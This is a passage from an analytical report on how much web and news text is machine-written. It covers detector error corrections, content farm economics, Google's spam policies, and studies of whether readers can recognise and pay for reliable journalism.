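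Two other studies sampled differently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted pages of any age in every language. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) looked only at newspapers. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites and classed 20.9% of recently archived ones as mostly machine-written.

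| Study | What it counts | Period | Share | Does it include human text edited by a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Yes, if the editing is substantial |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% | Yes, if the editing is substantial |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
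| Graphite | New English articles | January to March 2026 | 50% | Partly, where AI accounts for most of the article |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles in American newspapers | June to September 2025 | 9% | Yes |

Even the highest of these figures is well below some early forecasts. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, a 2022 report from Europol, the European police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

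### Correcting for detector error

Detectors miss some machine-written pages and flag some human-written ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. The flagged share of a sample combines correct and incorrect flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

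Rearranging this gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In Pew's data, the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages in 2026 and 1.09% in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Since the web held very little machine-written text in 2021, we can take 1.09% as the false-positive rate. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, we divide the difference of 8.26 percentage points by 88.9% (90% minus the false-positive rate) and get a true share of about 9.3%, almost the same as the flagged share. If it catches only 50%, we divide by 48.9% and get about 17%.

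Pew did not publish what share of machine-written text its detector catches. Visokay and colleagues tested the same detector on fully machine-written English texts that it had not been trained on, and it caught 72%. At that rate, the true share on .com sites would be nearly 12%, although the two teams used different cut-offs for the detector's score.

False positives matter most where machine-written text is rare. Pew's detector flagged 1.03% of .edu pages in 2026, against 0.57% in early 2021, so more than half of the recent flags may be mistakes. The 2026 rate for .edu also represents only about 16 flagged pages, and the .gov rate of 0.76% represents only about five. These figures support the conclusion that machine-written text is much rarer on university and government sites than on commercial ones, but they can't show whether it is growing there.

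Machine-written articles that the detectors miss are a greater concern for Graphite's estimate than human-written articles they wrongly flag. Its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles published before ChatGPT. They missed, on average, about 1% of the articles Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for both errors lowers the estimated machine-written share from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite measured the miss rate only on unedited model output, and many publishers have a person rewrite the draft. If such rewriting caused the detectors to miss 20% of machine-written articles, the true share would be about 62%.

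All of these studies except He and Govindan's rely at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram Labs, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. Pew used Pangram's free model and checked it against the company's commercial one on about 62,000 pages. The two models agreed on 96% of the pages, but two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%.

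### The largest count

Visokay and colleagues used these corrections in a much larger study. They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains (such as example.org) in 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. This excluded log-in screens and navigation pages and left 58% of the pages Common Crawl had captured.

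To measure false positives, they ran their detectors on 30 releases from before 2022. Their main detector, Pangram's free model, flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. They had set it to flag only 1% of the human-written texts in a test collection, so its error rate was far higher on ordinary web pages. To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free model had flagged.

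To measure sensitivity, the researchers used several collections of texts of known origin. A statistical model then estimated the true share and the error rates together, allowing the error rates to differ between types of page, and weighted the results to represent the whole archive. By this estimate, 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

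Among English-only pages, the estimate is 32.8%, about three times Pew's figure from a month earlier, which used the same archive and detector. Much of the difference arises because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with hardly any text, which the detector is unlikely to flag but Pew included in its total. They calculate that including these pages would lower their English estimate to between 13% and 19%. Pew's 10% is still lower, and the different cut-offs may explain some of the remaining gap.

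The faster growth is also hard to reconcile with Graphite's plateau. If half of new pages were machine-written every year, the machine-written share of all pages would keep rising, but by less each year. In the example of the archive that gains 200 pages a year, the share rises by 8.3 points in the first year, 6.0 in the second and 4.5 in the third. Growth would speed up only if something else changed. People may be using models more for pages that aren't articles, such as product and service descriptions, or to edit older pages. They may also be publishing more pages overall. Neither study separates these possibilities.

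The published margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is too narrow to rely on. Visokay and colleagues also fitted 16 variants of their model. Every variant that allowed the detectors' accuracy to change after 2021 and the true share to change over time gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. Holding accuracy fixed gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When they let the false-positive rate drift continuously in a smaller trial, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%. The detectors' flags alone don't show whether more text is machine-written or human writing has come to resemble machine-written text more closely.

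In the most recent releases, the study's second detector, an open-source program called Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged. The headline estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Pangram.

Still, the rise is probably real. The share of .com pages that Pew flagged has gone up in every half-year since ChatGPT's launch. On pages published since then, em dashes, which models use more than most people do, rose from 4.6 per 10,000 words in late 2024 to 11.2 in early 2026. Human writing is unlikely to have changed that much in 18 months, though some people may have picked up the habit from chatbots. The present level seems to be about a quarter of pages with a reasonable amount of text, give or take several percentage points.

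### What confuses detectors

New models are the most serious problem for detection. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because model-written text usually contains fewer surprising words. The method developed by He and Govindan combines Binoculars scores from 15 pages of each site. In 2025, it correctly identified nearly all the test sites they had made with Wix's AI website builder. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, and the method then failed to identify any of 67 new sites. It also missed every site the researchers made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, though they made only seven with each.

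Pangram's commercial detector did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a test, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Large studies therefore tend to use cheaper detectors, which are more likely to miss the newest text.

If a detector becomes less sensitive over time, growth in machine-written text can look like a plateau. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 90% of machine-written pages. If the true share is 10%, it flags 9.9% of pages. If its sensitivity later falls to 50% while the true share rises to 18%, it flags 9.8%. Graphite's plateau probably has another cause, since its detectors caught at least 95% of the articles from each recent model it tested. But a study that had not retested its detector would have difficulty ruling out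 this explanation.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. In one test, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those of 128 tokens. Pangram's free model requires at least 50 words. The large counts therefore leave out most individual comments, reviews and social media posts, and don't measure how much of that writing is machine-written. Length also affects false positives, but differently for each detector. On English pages from before 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest pages and 1.3% of the longest, while Pangram's free model flagged 3.7% of the shortest and 5.9% of the longest.

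Some human text is predictable to models because it appears so often in their training data. For this reason, He and Govindan's method wrongly classed a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written. Standard wording, such as the disclaimers at the bottom of a shop's pages, also causes false positives.

Detectors also perform worse in languages other than English. Pangram's free model caught 72% of the machine-written texts in an English test collection but only 36% in a collection covering eight other languages. The commercial version caught 71% of the same non-English texts, so they can be detected. Visokay and colleagues had no test texts in the languages of more than half the non-English pages in their sample, and the test texts they did have came from models of about 2023. Their estimate for non-English pages is 17.0%, but it ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the variants that fit the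 data reasonably well.

Detectors also differ in how they classify text that a model has edited. In a collection of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Pangram's free model flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. A study that uses Pangram will therefore count many texts as machine-written that a study using Binoculars would count as human. The difference between edited and generated text matters a great deal for whether machine-written text degrades training data, because a reporter who asks a model to tidy up an article has still done the reporting, while a page generated from a one-line instruction may contain none.

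### Where the machine-written pages are

Visokay and colleagues also found that machine-written text is more common on obscure sites than on prominent ones. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other domains link to a site and how well linked those domains are themselves. In the highest-ranked group, about 900 domains including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained generated or edited text in August 2026. In the lowest-ranked group, which consists mainly of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, the share was 27.5%. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain very little of this gap.

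The two least linked groups account for 79% of the increase since December 2021, but they also hold about 70% of the pages, so growth is only somewhat faster there than elsewhere. Readers also don't visit pages at random. Someone who followed links from site to site would spend about 30% of the time on the most central domains, which hold only about 4% of the pages across the whole period. Such a reader would come across a smaller share of machine-written text than the overall 24%.

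The estimates are 29.5% for .com domains, 14.6% for .org and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. Pew's ranking is similar, but its figures for .edu and .gov are only about 1%. The relative gap between the two studies is largest where machine-written text is rarest and detector errors matter most.

AI use is similarly uneven among American newspapers, many of which are reliable sources. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. By topic, the share was highest for weather, at 27.7%, and only 4.3% for conflict and war. Staff of Pangram Labs took part in the study, but the detector's false-positive rate appears low enough for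 this purpose, since it flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers published before December 2022.

In these newspapers, the detector flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English and 8% of those in English, the reverse of the pattern on the web as a whole. Most of the flagged non-English articles are in Spanish, and small bilingual papers may be using models to translate their own reporting. To check whether translation alone could trigger the detector, the researchers had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation usually made the detector less likely to flag an article, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the high rate, although they tried only one translation system.

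The newspaper study is also one of the few counts that included an accuracy check. Russell and colleagues checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong date, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. AI-generated articles are more common at small papers, which have fewer editors, so some of the gap may be due to the papers rather than the use of AI. The check also left out mixed articles, where a reporter may have used a model only to improve the wording. These make up 43% of the articles the detector flagged.

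An earlier measurement found a smaller share on Wikipedia. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) calibrated two detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles, or at least 4% after subtracting false positives, and a smaller share of new articles in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. The share across all of Wikipedia would have been much lower, because these figures cover only new articles.

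### Why the spread matters for training

The share of machine-written text in training data depends on which pages a developer keeps from an archive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of all pages in the August 2026 release are machine-written or machine-edited, compared with 33% of pages in English. Their estimate is 30% for pages of 300 words or more and 15% for those under 150 words, though part of this difference may be because detectors miss more short texts. The developers of Olmo 3 removed very short pages and pages not in English. On a 2026 crawl, these two routine steps would probably increase the machine-written share before any quality filter was applied.

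Preferring well-linked sites, or those of universities and governments, would reduce the share of machine-written text, but those sites can't supply enough text on their own. Pew's 2026 sample contained 2,240 pages from .edu and .gov domains and 41,116 from .com. Older releases are a more plentiful source. An equal mixture of pages from December 2021 and August 2026 would be about 13% machine-written or machine-edited, although the older half would contain nothing about recent events.

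The machine-written share can also rise because human-written pages disappear from the archive. Axios reported that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, and most of what they publish is presumably human-written. Suppose a crawl collects 1,000 pages, of which 240 are machine-written. If publishers block crawlers from 200 of the human-written pages, the machine-written share rises from 24% to 30% with no new machine-written pages.

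## Content farms, what they earn and how accurate they are

A count of machine-written pages gives a plumber's home page the same weight as a content farm's page. Content farms matter more to the argument because they compete with reliable producers for readers and advertisers. They existed before language models, and the best-known early one lost much of its traffic when Google changed its search ranking.

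### Content farms before language models

Demand Media, founded in 2006, ran sites such as eHow and Livestrong.com. Its software picked topics that people were searching for, and the company commissioned an article only if it expected the income to exceed the cost. Writers often received about $15 per piece, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) said the writers produced 2 million articles in a year. At $15 each, those would have cost $30 million. The company's revenue for 2010, which also came from videos and older articles, was $253 million. When it went public in January 2011, its market value was over $1 billion, more than that of the New York Times.

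A month later, Google released Panda, a ranking update meant to push low-quality pages down its results. *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that the update noticeably changed 11.8% of searches. The first version spared eHow, the most prominent farm, while competitors such as Mahalo fell in the results (Weintraub, *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*). A second round in April did hit eHow (Search Engine Land, *Panda Update*), and Demand Media reported a 20% fall in visits from search. Two years later, Search Engine Land found that the sites Panda had hit were still losing, except for one that had really recovered.

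Panda reduced the number of visits that a $15 article could expect, which was enough to undermine a business built on small margins per article. It did this without making articles more expensive to write or helping readers judge them. A dominant search engine can therefore determine much of what cheap text earns, even if readers never learn to recognize it. But the company that runs the search engine has to be willing to act, and Google was earning money from the pages it demoted. Demand Media's chief executive had described Demand Media as a large partner in AdSense, the Google service that places advertisements on other people's sites and shares the income.

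### Sites written mostly by models

He and Govindan tried to find the modern equivalent by classifying whole sites. They discarded pages that were too short, consisted mainly of lists or menus, or repeated text from elsewhere on the same site, then scored 15 of the remaining pages with the detector Binoculars. A simple classifier trained on sites of known origin used nine percentiles of those scores, from the 10th to the 90th, to decide whether the site was mostly machine-written. In tests, the method missed about 15% of machine-written sites when it used one page from each and 1.5% when it used 15. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of sites from 2014 and 0.6% of sites whose human text a model had only polished, so its results include little edited human writing.

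The method classed 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022 as mostly machine-written, 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025, and 20.9% of those from early 2026. The share probably fell because the method fails to recognize text from the newest models. Across all 117,069 sites in the sample, which goes back to 2020, the share is 7.3%.

Most of these sites are not content farms in the usual sense. He and Govindan sorted about 10,000 of them by purpose, and the largest group (36%) belonged to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Editorial sites made up 29%, online shops 14%, and sites that earn commission by sending readers to shops 10%. A plumber's machine-written page about boilers does not compete with a newspaper, but it may still end up in a training corpus.

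The sites do reach people who are looking for information. In 2025, He and Govindan entered the titles of 10,000 wikiHow guides into Bing and collected the top 20 results for each. They classed 13.6% of the sites they could analyse as mostly machine-written, and 44% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11, and showed them about as often. The second step of the argument requires platforms to treat machine-written text nearly the same as other text, and Bing did so at least for these searches.

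Two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results were at addresses that dated from before 2023. About a third of those older addresses had been unused or dormant. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Many of the others had been active sites that switched to machine-written text and then published faster. Among sites with a steady record of publishing, the typical machine-written site had 2.3 times as many new pages archived after ChatGPT's launch as before it, compared with 0.7 times for the typical site that wasn't machine-written. An old address may come with links and a familiar name, which give a new owner part of the previous site's reputation.

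Some owners run many sites. An AdSense account number identifies who receives a site's advertising income, and machine-written sites were about twice as likely as others to share a number with another site (17.3% against 8.8%). Both figures are probably too low, because a random sample includes only some of an owner's sites. The largest group had 18 sites with over 290,000 posts between them. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every post to one invented author with a machine-made portrait. Another group of 32 nearly identical sites carried no advertisements. They linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search ranking, so their customers were other websites.

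### Why one-off visits weaken reputation

Few of the machine-written sites try to bring readers back. He and Govindan found links for subscribing or donating on 3.1% of them, compared with 8.6% of other sites. They found tools for building an audience, such as newsletter software, on 2.3% of the machine-written sites and 7.1% of the others. The difference appears in every category of site, so a higher share of shops among the machine-written sites doesn't fully explain it. Their income seems to come mainly from people who visit only once, usually from a search or a recommendation.

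This removes much of the penalty for being wrong. In the earlier example of a trusted outlet, fabricating an article saved 6 and exposure cost 198 in future profit, so honesty was more profitable if the chance of exposure was above about 3%. That assumed that all later readers would know about the exposure. If only returning readers know, and they make a tenth of the outlet's visits, exposure costs about 20, and honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above about 30%. If returning readers make less than 3% of visits, fabrication is more profitable even when exposure is certain.

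A search engine, however, deals with the same sites every day. It can record which ones published false or copied material and send them fewer readers. If it does, even a site with no regular audience has something to lose. Demand Media could not easily have replaced eHow, but the owner of several sites can limit the loss by opening another one, unless the search engine links the new site to the old.

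### NewsGuard's count and the advertising money

The most widely quoted count of machine-written news sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard found 49 in its first count, in 2023. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gave a figure of 1,121 for November 2024, and NewsGuard's count reached 3,006 in March 2026 and 3,749 by about September.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, sets out four criteria a site must meet to be included in the tracker. There must be clear evidence that a model produced a substantial part of the content. There must also be strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight, so an outlet whose reporters use a model and check the result would not qualify. The content must be presented in a way that could lead an ordinary reader to think human journalists produced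 it, and the site must not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The rise from 49 sites to 3,749 exaggerates the growth. According to *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, NewsGuard's analysts originally searched for phrases that chatbots leave behind, which would find only the most careless sites. They now use Pangram's detector and review what it flags. They also apply only three criteria under the newer system, leaving out the one on human oversight. When NewsGuard (2026) announced the system in March, it put growth at 300 to 500 sites a month, but its tracker added only 743 in roughly the next six months. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

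NewsGuard's March list covered 16 languages but included far fewer machine-written news sites than exist. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that Jean-Marc Manach has identified over 15,000 such sites in French alone. Manach found that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Measures aimed at operators, such as closing their advertising accounts, could therefore affect many sites at once.

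Advertisers usually don't choose these sites. In programmatic advertising, software fills the space on a page, often according to who is looking at it, and a company may not know where its advertisements appear. *How Big Brands Support Unreliable AI-Generated Sites* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) identified 141 brands whose advertisements had appeared on such sites. In October 2025, a farm called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its sponsorship of the Super Bowl. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. NewsGuard reported that the story carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube, among others.

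The business grew quickly in 2026. DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where advertisements appear, counted over five times as many low-quality AI sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, with four times as much traffic (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*). Requests for advertisements from their pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. A request only offers space, so these figures don't show how much advertisers paid.

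### When a farm breaks even

The cost of writing an article has fallen much further than the income from one could have. On a budget of $300, He and Govindan used eight models to generate at least 1,172 test sites of about 15 pages each, which is at most 1.7 cents a page. Some of those models were cheap and old, and a farm might pay more for a better one.

Advertising rates vary widely, but if a page shows five advertisements and each earns $1 per thousand views, a visit earns half a cent.

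| | Demand Media's $15 article | Machine-written page at 1.7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Visits needed to cover the cost of writing | 3,000 | 3.4 |
| Cost of writing 290,000 posts | $4.35 million | About $4,900 |

A different advertising rate would change both visit counts but not their ratio, which is almost 900 to 1. Writing may no longer be the main expense for a small farm. NewsGuard lists a report that put the cost of starting one at $105. That amount would pay for about 6,000 pages, and the farm would need 21,000 visits to earn it back.

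The change also affects how well demotion works. Suppose an article receives 3,500 visits, and a ranking change like Panda cuts them by 20% to 2,800. The $15 article now loses money, but the machine-written page still earns $14. A search engine would have to cut the machine-written page's visits by 99.9% to make it unprofitable.

Few pages on a farm receive 3,500 visits, though. If anyone can add pages for 1.7 cents each, farms will probably keep adding them until the newest ones barely cover their cost, and even a modest demotion would then discourage them from adding more. DoubleVerify's figures fit that pattern, since the number of sites grew faster than their traffic. The total income may also be modest. At $1 per thousand, September's 834 million requests would have earned $834,000 if advertisers had filled every one. That is little compared with the news industry's advertising income,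 but it could pay for a great many pages at 1.7 cents each.

### How accurate the text is

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the web had become worse as machine-written text spread. They sampled, in 33 monthly batches, pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, and used the longest paragraph of each English page to represent it. They compared four AI-text detectors and chose Pangram's commercial one, which correctly classified every test text longer than 50 words. Pangram then gave them a grant to use it, but had no part in the study's design or analysis.

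For each month, they measured the share of text that a model had written or helped to write, along with six features of the pages. A correlation of 1 would mean a feature rose exactly in step with the machine-written share, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Expected change | Measure | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | Similarity of their content, as scored by a small language model | 0.47 | Yes |
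| The tone becomes more cheerful | Share of pages that a program classes as positive | 0.56 | Yes |
| More statements are false | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | No |
| Pages link less to other sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes more padded | How far a file-compression program can shrink it | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in short sequences of letters | 0.24 | No |

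Between 61% and 83% of American adults in a survey agreed with each of the six expectations, so the public expects worse than these results show.

Both effects are significant, but the difference in tone is much larger than the difference in similarity. Similarity in meaning was 33% higher among machine-written or machine-assisted sites than among others, but the scores were only 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1, so two random pages have little in common in either group. Average positivity scores were 0.70 for the machine-written or machine-assisted sites and 0.34 for the others. Some of that gap may come from the kind of site and not from the model. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 80% of mostly machine-written sites and 60% of others, and people selling something tend to write in a positive tone.

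Dolezal and colleagues' test for false statements would probably have missed an effect even if machine-written pages had twice the error rate of human-written ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence on them. Each person checked five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. Suppose 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false and 10% of those on machine-written pages. As the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the overall rate of false claims should rise from 5% to 6.75%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by 3.5 percentage points or more. The expected correlation between the machine-written share and the rate of false claims would then be about 0.13, but with 33 months of data it would have to be about 0.34 to be statistically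 significant.

It could also miss several kinds of bad text. The model selected specific claims, such as dates and statistics, and left out vague ones. The checkers took an average of 41 minutes over five articles, which is less than two minutes per claim if each article had the maximum of five claims. Only claims that the evidence contradicted counted as errors, so an invented quotation from an untraceable customer would be marked "not enough evidence" and leave the error rate unchanged. Jonas Dolezal, one of the researchers, acknowledged in comments reported by The Decoder (*Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*) that AI could be adding claims that nobody can verify.

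By contrast, Russell and colleagues found errors far more often in AI-labelled newspaper articles than in human-written ones. Both results can be right. Russell and colleagues compared the two kinds of article directly and counted an article as faulty if it contained a single error, while Dolezal and colleagues looked for a trend in the share of false claims across the web. News also contains more names, quotations and recent events for a model to get wrong than a page about boiler maintenance.

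A farm can also be accurate because it copies. Many of the French sites that Manach found translate or paraphrase journalists' articles. If the original is right and the model doesn't garble it, the copy would pass a fact-check while free-riding on the newsroom that paid for the reporting and taking visits from it. The existing evidence therefore doesn't show that most machine-written text is false, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of the harm that farms do to reliable producers.

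### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

In March 2024, Google introduced a spam policy against "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes this as typically involving large amounts of unoriginal text of little or no value to users, "no matter how it's created". An earlier rule focused on automation, while the new one applies equally to people and models. Google therefore has to judge whether a page is useful, but doesn't have to prove who wrote it. The policy allows machine-written pages that are original and helpful, but not farms that rewrite other people's articles, even if every sentence is true.

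Google expected this update and its earlier efforts to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by a combined 40%. By late April, Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reported a 45% reduction. This figure is Google's assessment of its own work and describes results just after the update, before most of the growth that DoubleVerify measured.

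Later evidence is mixed. Visokay and colleagues found that machine-written text is more common on poorly linked sites than on prominent ones. Sites with few links generally have a harder time ranking well in search results. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of fake local news sites that Google's products avoided promoting. So Google's filters catch some of this material.

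They work less well in the feeds that recommend articles to people who haven't searched for anything. The French farms aim for one such feed, Google Discover. Another is the "For You" tab of Google News, where articles from Brown Brothers Media often held the top positions in 2026. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company bought struggling publications, including *VegOut* and *Space Daily*, and filled them with machine-written articles under the names of invented experts. They found plagiarism and fabrication in the articles more than two years after Google introduced its rule. When they asked Google about the sites, it gave a general comment and took no lasting action that they could see. Google appeared to act only after they published their investigation in September. By the end of that month, Brown Brothers had stopped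 publishing, at least temporarily.

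## Whether readers can tell reliable reporting apart and will pay for it

When search engines and feeds fail to filter out a content farm, readers have to judge its articles themselves. Hidden quality can ruin a market only if readers can't tell which articles are reliable and nothing they know about the publisher helps them. Most experiments have tested whether people can recognize machine-written text, which is a different skill from recognizing unreliable text. Better evidence comes from three markets where researchers observed what buyers did: a German newspaper, a stock-research site and a platform for hiring freelancers.

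### How well people recognize machine-written text

Without help, most people do little better than guess when they try to tell AI-generated text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated material from human work. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. One came from an experiment in which 21 women exchanged messages with a partner. When the researchers warned them that the partner might be a chatbot, they were right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 52% without the warning, which people reading the web rarely get.

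Ramos's method makes people look somewhat worse at spotting AI text than they are, because it bases each margin of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. In one of the studies, two raters of applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the method doesn't count them as clearly better than chance because there were only two of them.

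Practice seems to help more than instruction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites one experiment in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, and another in which people who used language models daily for their own writing recognized machine-written nonfiction with high accuracy. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 annotators, who judged texts from 16 collections in nine languages. That study sought the upper limit of human ability, so ordinary readers would probably do worse. The machine-written texts were less concrete, less varied and weaker on cultural nuance. Prompts that explained these differences to the model partly closed the gap in over half of cases, so these clues may not last.

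There is little evidence on news specifically. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that participants gave human-written and machine-written news almost the same scores for how human it seemed. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, so the comparison includes only around 50 judgements of human-written news.

Readers seem to be better at judging whether a text is true than whether a machine wrote it, and judging truth matters more for the lemons problem. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged both the origin and the truth of machine-written items. They got the origin right for 45% of the legitimate items and 59% of the fake ones, and the truth right for 66% and 75%.

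An accuracy of 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knows the answer for 40% of items and guesses the rest would reach it. At the invented prices in the earlier article example, 70% accuracy would still keep reliable producers in business until fewer than 17% of articles were reliable. Readers' judgement would therefore delay a collapse for a long time, but not indefinitely. The models in the test included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models may write more convincing falsehoods.

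### A newspaper that its readers trust

Readers usually have some idea of who published an article when they judge it. The field experiment that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite took place at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids. Campante, Durante and colleagues, one of whom works for the newspaper, give the fullest account in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026).

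In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a quiz with three pairs of pictures. Half of them, chosen at random, had to say which pictures in each pair, if any, a model had generated. The other half saw only real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. The first group got 28% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers (left, right, both or neither).

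The AI quiz made people more worried and slightly less trusting. Compared with the other group, their concern about misinformation was 0.31 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). Their trust in news sources and social media platforms was 0.05 standard deviations lower on average, although Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1 in a 2025 version of the paper. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell too, by 0.02 points from 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

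Yet these people used the newspaper more. The researchers could follow about 6,000 participants on its website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited its pages 2.5% more often than the control group. From the sixth day on, the difference was smaller and could have been chance. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.2 percentage points higher, which means about a third fewer had cancelled.

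Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, so they value an outlet less if its reports are noisier. Fakes add noise Δ to other outlets' reports, but a good newspaper can screen some of it out, so its own noise rises by only αΔ, where α is less than 1. Readers trust the newspaper less because its reports are noisier. But its lead in accuracy over other outlets grows by (1 − α)Δ, so it is worth more to readers relative to the alternatives. In a lemons market, by contrast, readers can't tell which outlet does the screening.

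With about 3,000 subscribers in each group, the effect of 1.2 percentage points on subscriptions amounts to only about 37 people. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. The quiz had no effect on how much people said they would pay for news. So worry about fakes may help a trusted newspaper keep its paying readers, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that it will attract new ones.

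It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In a follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different and smaller sample, the treatment made no measurable difference to concern or trust. The quiz used pictures, so the effect may not extend to text. The same researchers ran a larger trial in autumn 2025, with about 150,000 subscribers and an article on how to spot fake videos. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), gives no results.

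Other readers might react differently. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, videos about AI and political disinformation made people classify more news as false but no better at telling true news from false. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people who grow sceptical of the news media turn to alternative channels. Subscribers to a respected newspaper are probably the least likely to do that.

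### Analysts with a record on one site

Seeking Alpha is a website where investors publish analyses of companies. Few of its authors are well known, but regular readers can get to know their work. Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou studied about 76,000 of its articles, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarizes their results. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of articles that detectors flagged as AI-assisted rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5%. The share fell steeply after the site declared AI use equivalent to plagiarism in 2023 and enforced a ban.

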